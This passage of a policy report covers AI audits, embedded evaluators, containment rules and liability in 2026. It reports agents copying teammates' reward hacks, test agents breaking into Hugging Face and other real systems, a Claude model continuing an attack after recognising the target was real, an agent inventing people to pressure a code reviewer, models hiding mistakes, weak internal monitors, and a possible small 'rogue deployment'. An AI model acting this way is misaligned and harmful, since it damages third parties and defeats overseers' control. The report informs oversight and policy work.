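Testing agents individually may also miss what they do in groups. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat. When the teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of those who saw it cheated too. Labelling the cheat "rejected" reduced copying somewhat, but most agents still copied it. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A certificate for one agent should therefore not automatically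 cover a team, even if every member runs on the same model.

### Who gets into the building

Auditors need access to a company's internal records and staff, which the company controls. Companies have often controlled publication of the findings too. OpenAI's sample contracts from November 2025 required outside testers to get its written approval before publishing and made the contract terms confidential.

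METR had more freedom in a joint assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each company let METR use its most capable internal models and explained how those models were monitored. METR examined whether the agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded they could plausibly start a small one, but couldn't make it highly resistant to security measures.

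The companies could not veto the joint report, but each could redact its own information, or leave silently before approving any of that information for publication. Readers would therefore not know if a fifth company had joined and then left. METR also acknowledges that its need for good relations with the companies affected some of its decisions. It left out some unflattering claims that were not solidly defensible or especially relevant.

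In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar promise. Like bank supervisors, the resulting "embedded" evaluators work inside the companies they examine, but on quite different terms.

| | Anthropic, October 2026 | OpenAI, November 2026 |
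|---|---|---|
| Who examines | Six METR staff; SecureBio and Accenture also act as evaluators | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Depth of access | Employee-like for METR, less for the others | A set of models, records and tools agreed with each assessor |
| Duration | Ongoing | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo |
| Veto over publication | None over METR's reports | No general veto, but Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
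| Redaction and delay | Anthropic can require some redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |
| Payment | METR takes none | METR and Transluce take none |

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they examine. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, emphasises the lack of a veto over METR's conclusions, while EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) emphasises the redactions. METR can therefore publish an unwelcome conclusion but may have to leave out the evidence for it.

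The terms changed only recently. On 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published a METR review under the older terms, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They had only Anthropic's own report to work from. Anthropic could have vetoed their review but did not, and it made no redactions.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced four narrower projects. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will examine training, tests and internal use for signs that models are undermining OpenAI's control over them or their successors. They will also ask whether the models' reasoning would reveal such behaviour. METR will search for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Goodfire will analyse models'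 internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the help but thinks Goodfire's part looks more like contract work than an independent assessment.

The rules on quoting staff are unusually strict. Apollo may publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how that refusal limits the findings. This is an improvement on the 2025 contracts because readers can at least learn where the gaps are.

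In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says it will check how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating. It says its access is not "employee-like". OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on requests for further access, though Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI refused. An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings. At least one of the models involved is for internal use only, and the public will learn nothing about it, even though Apollo considers internal use one of the main dangers.

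Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said the programme fell far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that it expected to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they could ask to speak to employees not on the approved list.

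### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's earlier work at Anthropic shows why an auditor should check a company's reasoning as well as its conclusion. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. In its review, METR (2026) agreed with that conclusion but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small survey of its staff, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence, but other evidence, including METR's own tests of the model, persuaded it that the risk was very low.

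The next investigation was much larger. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, at a level equivalent to about two and a half full-time employees (Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026)). They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI, but did not try the unreleased models themselves.

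They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. One important piece of evidence was a capability index that combines many tests into a single score. METR compared how quickly the score rose before and after October 2025:

speed-up = later growth per year ÷ earlier growth per year

The main estimate was that progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR said that an overall figure near 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it.

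METR subjectively estimated that perhaps 80% of the current speed-up was due to AI, mostly because AI helps people do research. Anthropic's staff disagreed about this estimate. In informal polls, staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave the polls little weight because a researcher who sets up experiments faster may still have to wait for the results.

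Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 described the acceleration as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR could compare this with the private version, which put the central estimate just below two and stated that the true figure might be higher (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). From one of its indicators, METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97. The public wording was literally accurate but understated how close Anthropic was to a factor of two. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

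The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets an early-warning threshold for acceleration. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold. No outsider could have discovered this by testing a finished model.

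Yet outsiders can't fully check METR's work either. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made the findings harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies accelerate. That is a reasonable ground for withholding the evidence from competitors, but not from a government that can keep it confidential. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, supports a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic to obtain it.

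Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR had not reached a conclusion, so the public still has no independent figure for the split.

### Auditing agents already in use

An audit of the Lisbon agent would start with what the agent can access. The examiner would check whether the payment card has a spending limit, whether the agent can alter customer records, and whether the stop control works. The examiner should then be able to tell from the logs whether the agent has stayed within its limits. If the firm has recorded only successful bookings, the examiner will learn little about failed attempts.

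Logs can be very informative, but reading them takes a lot of work. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three people spent six days at OpenAI, rather than the planned two, studying transcripts of the agents that had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI chose the range of dates, and supplied a fuller set of transcripts after METR pointed out that the earlier ones were incomplete. The investigators took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. Routine checks on a small firm's agent, such as the quarterly tests under AIUC-1, would have to be far cheaper.

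Companies that sell agents disclose very little about third-party testing. In the index by Staufer and colleagues, at most seven of the 30 agents had publicly documented testing of this kind. Outsiders may have tested the underlying model thoroughly but not the product built on it. Some companies may have unpublished test results, but these don't help customers choose between agents, or help website owners whose sites an agent might crash.

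### A draft law and a voluntary accord

The Great American AI Act, a draft federal bill from June 2026, would give audits legal force and combine them with incident reports, penalties and a three-year preemption of state law. The combination is sensible because incident reports can reveal problems that arise between audits, and penalties give reluctant companies a reason to cooperate with examiners.

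Preemption is the bill's most contentious part. Companies would have one set of rules to follow instead of dozens, but if the federal audits proved weak, states would have to wait three years to make up for it, and developers may replace their models many times in that period. Depending on the final wording, the bill might also interrupt state experiments such as Connecticut's planned pilot with licensed verifiers. The bill is still a draft and, like the liability bills, will have to start again in the next Congress if this one doesn't pass it.

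The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, from September 2026, is further along because companies only had to sign it. It sets out four layers of control but is voluntary and has no penalties. Anthropic describes one of its pledges as working with "independent external auditors or evaluators". The "or" gives companies a lot of leeway, because an evaluator might only test a model, whereas an auditor would normally check the company's conduct against a standard.

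The first programmes show how much latitude the accord leaves companies. Anthropic mentioned the accord when it gave METR employee-like access. OpenAI presented its much narrower assessments as fulfilling its commitments under the same accord. Mowshowitz considers that claim plausible, though he thinks the assessments fall short of Altman's promise. A company that offered still less would risk criticism but not a fine.

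### Independence, standards and outdated findings

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and has only as much authority over Anthropic as Anthropic allows. Some METR staff also have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and METR shares a research centre with some of those employees. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

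Gyges wrote this in September, and METR's later work answers part of his criticism. METR publicly contradicted the impression Anthropic had given in its August report. It also disclosed that a team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and it had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. But METR notes that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Refusing payment doesn't remove that pressure, because an organisation that exists to study advanced models needs access to them as much as a commercial auditor needs fees.

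Commercial auditors face both pressures. OpenAI offered to pay all its outside testers in 2025 and said that payment never depended on the results. Such a policy rules out paying for favorable results, but a tester who hopes to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient. The comparison with bank supervisors fails because a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. A regulator could address both pressures by assigning auditors and paying them from a levy on the industry, but this would require a law.

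Auditors also lack a common standard for judging models. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, has said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to a TechCrunch report cited by EconoTimes. Transluce will use AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, to document the conditions it works under. This will help readers judge how freely the examiners could work, but it doesn't define how safe a model has to be. Until someone defines that, two competent auditors could examine the same company and disagree about whether it had passed.

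Findings can also be out of date by the time they are published. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal agents, as it stood on 21 July 2026, and found weaknesses. By the time the findings came out, OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected systems in use, but METR had not verified the fixes. Embedded evaluators could help because they can notice changes as they happen. METR also favours periodic assessments of whole companies over reviews tied to each product launch. Periodic reviews would suit deployers too, if a major change triggered an extra one. If the Lisbon firm gave its agent write access to the customer database a week after a quarterly test, it should not be able to rely on the old certificate for the rest of the quarter.

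## Case reports: the agent breaches of 2026 and the rules on containment

When an audit shows that an agent has too much access, containment is meant to take that access away. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all disclosed that models under test had got into real organisations' systems. Two days after OpenAI's first disclosure, two members of Congress introduced a bill that would let the federal government order companies to shut down dangerous models.

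### OpenAI and Hugging Face

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI and searching for the answers. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest came from GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had left off the safeguards it puts on its products because the test was meant to measure the models' full abilities.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. OpenAI's technical report adds that they downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into four accounts on four other services, according to an update to OpenAI's first announcement (OpenAI, 2026). The agents got into OpenAI's own research systems as well, but OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data. Hugging Face's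 *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no tampering with the company's public models and datasets. Hugging Face told law enforcement about the attack.

OpenAI had several warnings before the break-in:

- **Late May:** an OpenAI team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents and reaching the internet without permission.
- **27 June:** a security tool raised an alarm, and staff traced the activity to a run of the same test. The staff on call advised that the run didn't need to stop.
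- **5 July:** OpenAI took an internal service offline after agents had compromised and overloaded it. Cybersecurity tests resumed two days later.
- **11–13 July:** agents broke into Hugging Face.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face announced the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible.
- **19 July:** another alarm led OpenAI to investigate. It made the connection to Hugging Face the next day and went public on 21 July.

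Eight days after the break-in started, and three days after the victim announced it, OpenAI began the investigation that uncovered the breach. The first sign had appeared in May, nearly eight weeks before the investigation began. OpenAI accepts that it should have responded faster to some early signs. The leaders who dealt with the July outage didn't realise how significant the agents' messages were, even though another team had seen some of those messages in May.

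By 23 July, OpenAI's staff had reported that every job using that family of research models was shut down. Two days later the company stopped all training and use of the main model, and on 29 July it shut down another saved version it had missed. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August.

### The disclosures that followed

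OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude got into real systems belonging to three organisations. In the most serious case, Claude reached a database holding several hundred rows of a company's data. In another, a malicious program that Claude had published ran on 15 real systems, and Claude obtained and used a security company's credentials. Anthropic managed to contact two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

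All six runs took place in test environments supplied by Irregular, a security-testing contractor. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies left the connection open. Anthropic therefore considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That view is fair for its newest model, which stopped once it concluded that its target was real, but less convincing for Claude Opus 4.7, which recognised in all four of its runs that it was attacking a real system and carried on.

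Other developers had used Irregular too. On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that one of its models had broken into a real website during an Irregular test. In *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, Sabin (2026) reports that Google's Gemini got into three companies' systems in May, and that a similar breach involved Meta's models. Google contacted the three companies, and Irregular changed its testing process. But Google confirmed the breaches only after the *Wall Street Journal* reported them, about seven weeks after Irregular says it notified the developers.

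Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) left internet access on so that its tests would resemble a real attack. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project and invented several people to pressure the volunteer reviewing the code. The reviewer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. Its staff ended every run within an hour of the first alert.

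| Case | Began | Found | Time to discovery | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models and Hugging Face | 11 July | 19–20 July by OpenAI | About 8 days | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
| Anthropic models at Irregular | April | 24 July | About 3 months | 30 July by Anthropic |
| OpenAI model at Irregular | No date given | OpenAI learned on 29 July | Unknown | 4 August by OpenAI |
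| Anthropic and OpenAI models at AISI | 25 July | 28 July | 3 days | 4 August by AISI |
| Google model at Irregular | May | Late July | 2–3 months | 18 September by the *Wall Street Journal*, then Google |

More cases emerged in September. Outside researchers found about 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki for software developers, and OpenAI admitted that it had not told the public its agents had written to outside websites (SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026)). On 16 September the company disclosed six further incidents, the earliest from October 2025. In some, models hid mistakes or uploaded files to public websites.

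OpenAI also promised to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). Complex cases involving third parties will take longer. A breach like the one at Hugging Face would therefore have no fixed deadline, although outsiders most need a quick warning in such cases.

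### How much a few self-reported cases can prove

The Hugging Face breach shows that agents can attack a company unconnected to their developer without being told to, and that a leading developer can miss the signs for weeks. The main facts are credible because the victim published its own account before it knew who was responsible. METR and Redwood Research also investigated how the agents behaved, but their investigation covered only 26 June to 13 July, so it left out the warnings in May and the days OpenAI took to notice the break-in.

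The cases are much weaker evidence of how often agents do this. Anthropic found problems in 6 of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, while AISI found them in one in 12 runs. Anthropic searched a huge collection of assorted tests, whereas AISI counted runs of one very hard challenge with internet access, so the gap does not mean that AISI's models were 2,000 times more dangerous.

In AISI's figures, Claude Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35, but these results can't support a reliable ranking of the two models because the runs were not independent. Most of the actions were part of a single sustained effort by one agent, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind.

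The number of known cases also depends on who looks and who publishes, so a developer with no reported breaches may have been careful or lucky, or may not have looked. Anthropic searched because OpenAI had gone public, Google confirmed a newspaper story, and outsiders found the wiki. Even a large search can miss cases. 0dev's *Anthropic Discloses Fourth Incident of Unsanctioned Claude Access to Live Systems*, a post on a little-known site, describes a further breach from January 2026. If the post is accurate, that breach predates all the cases Anthropic reported in July.

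Tyler Johnston, who runs the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States wouldn't cover these events. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate or review the most serious ones. That would help regulators far more than further voluntary announcements, because a complete log would show how often controls work as well as how often they fail.

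### Isolation during testing

Isolation keeps an agent away from real systems during a test. A legal duty to isolate agents would require a developer to prove before the test that the agent can't reach anything outside the test environment, and to monitor the agent while the test runs.

The Irregular cases show that such a rule must make someone responsible. Otherwise the developer and the contractor can each assume that the other has checked the environment. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. Anthropic acknowledges that either side could have checked the connection or read the logs more carefully. The developer should have the main duty, because it can refuse to supply a model until the contractor shows that the environment is sealed.

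Experts disagree about how much isolation can achieve. Fried and Sabin report that many security specialists say basic controls would have prevented a lot of these incidents. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reply that better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents improve. There is evidence for both views. Someone should have noticed the open connection at Irregular, but OpenAI's agents exploited previously unknown software flaws, and a regulator can only require a company to fix flaws that are known.

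Monitoring gives staff a second chance to stop an agent when isolation fails. OpenAI has monitors that check models' written reasoning, but it wasn't using them on the tests involved. It calculates that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI made the calculation afterwards, when it knew what to look for. An alert is also useless if nobody acts on it, as happened on 27 June. OpenAI now expects staff who receive one of the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This could easily become a legal requirement, because an inspector can check the records to see whether staff met the deadline.

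A complete ban on internet access during tests would make them less realistic. AISI wanted to know what a capable attacker could do with these models, and real attackers use the internet. It will now require a specific justification each time it allows access, and is adding monitors that can block an action. A law could impose the same requirements, with more safeguards for more realistic tests.

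### Restricted access

A developer can also limit who uses a model. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would offer the model only to a small group of trusted organisations because it was so good at hacking. Fortune (2026) names Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase among the members of the programme, called Project Glasswing. Members could use the model to find flaws in their own software before attackers had a comparable tool.

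Anthropic chose the members itself. A legal version would need rules for who qualifies, and these would be difficult to write because restrictions can also keep out people who need help. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the July attack with leading commercial models, their safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish a victim studying malicious code from an attacker writing it. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, on its own computers. OpenAI later added the company to its programme for trusted security users, but a victim needs that access before an attack. Any compulsory scheme should therefore approve defenders in advance, including small ones that developers wouldn't think to invite.

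Restricting who can use a model also doesn't control what it does for the users who remain. AISI was the kind of organisation a developer would trust, but Mythos 5 carried out 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions there.

### Withdrawal from use

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but shelved it. Reuters reported on 28 September, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

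OpenAI cancelled the model before release, so no customer lost a service. Withdrawing a model is much less disruptive then than after thousands of companies have built agents on it, which is a good argument for testing early. But OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and made the decision itself. Under commercial pressure, another developer might lower its standard instead of cancelling a release. A law could require developers to state their criteria in advance and report the results to a regulator. The Sanders and Casar superintelligence ban would go further by making it illegal to develop some systems.

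A company that cancels a model's release may still use the model internally. OpenAI went further with the research model behind the Hugging Face breach, deactivating and encrypting it and blocking its researchers' access. A legal duty to withdraw a dangerous model would need to require these steps, because otherwise the developer could comply while still running thousands of copies internally.

### Shutdown on official order

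In June 2026, the US Commerce Department placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic, the government had learned that Amazon researchers could get around Fable 5's safeguards and use it to find and exploit security flaws. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the controls applied only to foreign nationals. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month, and the models became available again.

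This is the closest real case to a shutdown on official order, although the government never ordered one. It shows that a government can get a leading model switched off quickly and that the company can later restore it. But officials used export law, which was designed to control who receives a technology, when the problem was what the model could do for anyone. American users lost access because of a rule that didn't apply to them, and a company with better identity checks could have kept serving Americans, including criminals.

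### The Lieu and Moran bill

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill on 23 July 2026. It would require the most powerful AI models to have a "kill switch" that lets the company shut them down, and would create an explicit power to order a shutdown.

| Question | Answer in the bill |
|---|---|
| Who is covered? | Companies with the most powerful frontier models |
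| What triggers an order? | Certain emergencies, including a loss of control |
| Who gives the order? | The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) |
| What can it require? | A shutdown or some other limit on the model |
| What is the penalty for having no kill switch? | Up to $2 million a day |
| What is the penalty for defying an order? | Up to $20 million a day |
| What do later rules decide? | Which companies, models and security incidents count |

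The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of DHS, would write those rules. This keeps a technical threshold that would soon be out of date from being fixed in statute. But it leaves the most important questions open, including whether the bill would apply to a model that a company uses only internally. OpenAI used its research model only internally, so the bill might not have covered the breach that had made headlines two days earlier.

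The biggest developers could afford the penalties for some time. A company that went a whole year without a kill switch could owe $730 million. Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement equals the penalty for defying an order for 75 days. A developer in a close race might decide that a few weeks of defiance was worth the money, though it would also risk damage to its reputation and further government action.

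California's Senate Bill 1047 was a forerunner of the federal bill. It would have required developers to be able to fully shut down a model before they began training it, if the model cost more than $100 million to train and exceeded a threshold of computing power. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, arguing that a law aimed at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security because smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. The federal bill is open to the same criticism unless the agency's rules are based on what a model can do as well as its size.

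Several AI safety groups have praised the Lieu and Moran bill. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the Alliance for Secure AI, said no existing law guarantees that companies can shut down their most powerful models when something goes wrong. Like the liability bills, the Lieu and Moran bill will lapse if the current Congress doesn't pass it.

### Copies that nobody can recall

A kill switch works only on copies of a model that somebody controls. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable computers can run it, and an order to the developer won't stop those copies. For example, the developer of GLM-5.2 couldn't have stopped Hugging Face from using it. OpenAI expects openly available models to soon match the abilities of the models in the July breach.

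Supporters can reply that an imperfect shutdown switch is still useful, because the most capable models usually run on their developers' own systems or those of a few cloud companies. SB 1047 took this approach, applying its shutdown duty only to copies the developer controlled. For open-weight models, the government would have to act before publication, which would be more like licensing than shutdown.

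Even copies under a developer's control can be hard to find. OpenAI had strong reasons to shut down its research models quickly, but the last known version was still running nine days after the company had connected them to Hugging Face. If DHS had issued an order on 20 July and the rules had counted every day until that version stopped, OpenAI could have owed up to $180 million. Companies would therefore need an up-to-date inventory of where their models are running, and regular shutdown drills to check that it is complete.

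Officials would also have to know who should receive a shutdown order. When Hugging Face announced the attack, it didn't know which model was behind it. By the time OpenAI worked this out, the attack on Hugging Face was over. A shutdown order could then have prevented further damage but not the original breach. The power to order a shutdown would be much more useful if developers had to report a suspected loss of control within hours.

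### Users who depend on the model

If the Lisbon firm's agent stopped while moving records to a new database, it could leave half of them in the old one. A similar interruption at a hospital or power company could do much more harm. The June suspension lasted less than a month, but it affected every user of two models at once, whatever they were using them for.

The bill allows for this to some extent, because DHS could limit a model instead of shutting it down, for example by blocking internet access or new tasks while letting agents finish safe work already under way. SB 1047 would also have required developers to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure. Besides keeping a second supplier's model in reserve, deployers can make sure staff can do essential jobs without an agent. That costs money, but it is worthwhile even if the government never issues an order.

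The harder decision is how sure officials must be before they act. The agents may have finished by the time officials have proof. But if officials act on every alarming report, companies will stop relying on models that the government can switch off, or will move to open models that it can't. A short initial order that expires unless officials justify it would reduce both risks.

### Models that never leave the company

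The main model in the Hugging Face breach wasn't available to customers, and one of Anthropic's three incidents also involved an internal research model. Keeping a model inside the company protects the public from misuse by customers, but the model can still cause harm through its own mistakes. That danger may increase if the company gives internal models fewer safeguards and more access to its systems. After its own incident, AISI similarly warned about capable agents that exceed their authority in research settings.

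One reply is that internal use is the easiest kind to control, because the developer owns the computers and can impose restrictions without inconveniencing customers. OpenAI found that, in the same test, adding the instructions and software used with ChatGPT could reduce its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. It now requires monitoring of its more capable models' reasoning whenever they use tools in training or tests. But developers can't apply every safeguard everywhere, because some tests are meant to find out what a model can do without them.

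Lawmakers could resolve much of this by basing the rules on what a model can do and what it can reach, whether or not it has customers. An internal model with strong hacking skills and a possible route to the internet would need tested isolation, live monitoring and a working stop control from the first day of training. The cost would fall mainly on a few large developers and the outside testers they lend their models to.

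## How the instruments support or undermine one another

Few lawmakers would rely on a single instrument. The Lisbon firm could face an audit, a licence condition, an insurance requirement and a lawsuit over the same agent, and each would affect how the firm responded to the others. Some combinations work well, but others give companies a reason to hide problems or leave victims with less than before.

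### Audit reports as evidence in court

Liability can discourage audits and incident reports, much as Ramakrishnan expects it to discourage developers from studying their own models' risks. Suppose an examiner warns the Lisbon firm in March that its agent can install programs with no limit on outgoing requests. The firm puts off the repair, and in May the expenses program crashes the guesthouse's website. The owner's lawyer obtains the March report, which proves that the firm knew about the danger. The firm would have been easier to defend if it had never hired the examiner.

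The Trump administration hardened its approach to this problem within weeks. When it unveiled its accord with AI companies on 29 September 2026, the vice president praised working with companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had told Congress that month that making developers liable was the best way to guarantee safety, Stanciuc reports. On 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent a fake tip to police during testing, Trump's new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told companies to disclose incidents immediately. It warned that it would not tolerate "delayed notification", though Eastland notes that it did not specify any consequences.

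Five weeks later, the task force urged federal agencies to limit companies' regulatory liability for the next 12 months, and possibly longer. It feared that existing standards for acting on cyber incidents had a "chilling effect" on information sharing. Eastland (2026), in *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure*, reports this from an unnamed official's account of a private meeting on 12 November.

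This is evidence that officials worry about companies becoming less candid, but not that any company kept quiet for this reason. The advice also covers only action by regulators. The guesthouse owner could still sue, so a developer that feared large damages claims would have almost as much reason to say nothing. And if agencies were lenient about every incident, a company that hid a breach would benefit as much as one that reported it.

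A better rule would protect only companies that report promptly, as the American aviation system does for pilots who report near misses. For private lawsuits, lawmakers could keep the examiner's report out of court but let victims prove the same facts from logs and witnesses. That would encourage more candid reports, although victims might never learn what evidence to look for.

Another option is to put developers who stay silent at a disadvantage in court. ARI suggests that courts presume a developer liable if the victim shows that the agent departed from published reliability methods or industry best practice. The developer could rebut this by showing that it met the relevant standards or, if none existed, maintained reasonable safeguards. A developer with a good audit would then have a reason to show it to the court.

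Audits can also help courts decide what counts as reasonable care, but only if the standards are public, because a judge can't compare a developer's conduct with an unpublished standard. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the administration had not released it.

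### Certificates that protect developers

A government could also reward developers for letting examiners in. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a safe harbour that works as follows:

1. A government commission licenses private bodies to set safety and security standards. These bodies must have technical expertise and be independent of the industry.
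2. A developer may apply to any of them for a certificate. The certifier then audits the developer every year.
3. People harmed by someone else's misuse of a certified developer's model can't sue the developer in tort.
4. The developer loses this protection if the certifier withdraws the certificate, or if the developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.
5. The commission audits the certifiers and can withdraw their licences.

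Ball compares AI to the telephone network, where victims of phone fraud can't sue the phone company. He also worries that judges and juries without technical expertise would write the first safety standards, one unusual case at a time. Litigation is wasteful too, because only about half the money awarded reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85% under the federal programme for vaccine injuries.

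The telephone comparison works when a user tells an agent to commit fraud. It is less convincing when the agent chooses the harmful step itself, because a telephone does not choose whom to call. Ball's protection might not cover the guesthouse crash, because nobody intended misuse, but the developer could argue that the firm misused the agent by letting it act freely on a live server.

California considered a much broader shield in SB 813. Fathom, the nonprofit behind the idea of licensed verifiers, sponsored the bill and expected to qualify as a certifier. Ball was a fellow at Fathom. Legislators then weakened the shield and eventually removed it.

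| Version of SB 813 | Effect of a certificate or audit in court | What it would mean for the guesthouse owner |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | A complete defence to claims for injury or property damage, except for intentional misconduct | No claim against the developer or the firm, however careless they were |
| Amendments agreed in April 2025 | The court presumes that the developer took due care, but evidence can overturn this | A harder case against the developer; the firm has no special protection |
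| Law signed in September 2026 | An audit is relevant but not conclusive | Either defendant can cite an audit, and she can dispute it |

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025), an analysis of the bill's first version, gives the example of a company that buys certified software for self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems, and puts the cars on the road anyway. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the family could sue neither the company nor the developer under the bill. The committee also pointed out that companies using certified AI would have a reason not to look for dangers, because they could lose their protection only if intent were proved. Legal protection meant to encourage openness could therefore discourage it among deployers.

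Both the committee and ARI expect certifiers to compete on leniency. If every certificate gives the same protection, developers have reason to choose the least demanding certifier. Ball replies that the commission could withdraw a lax certifier's licence, which would end the protection of all its clients. Suppose companies A and B use the same lenient certifier, and it loses its licence after B's model causes a major disaster. A would lose its protection too, so both companies have a reason to choose a stricter certifier from the start.

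This reply is only partly convincing. The commission might hesitate to expose several leading developers to lawsuits at once because of one company's accident. It would also need enough expertise to recognise certifiers' poor work before a disaster. ARI doubts that California's attorney general, who would have supervised certifiers under the original bill, could have judged whether their methods were obsolete. And unless the withdrawal applied to past harm, the people whose injuries showed that the certifier was lax might have no claim.

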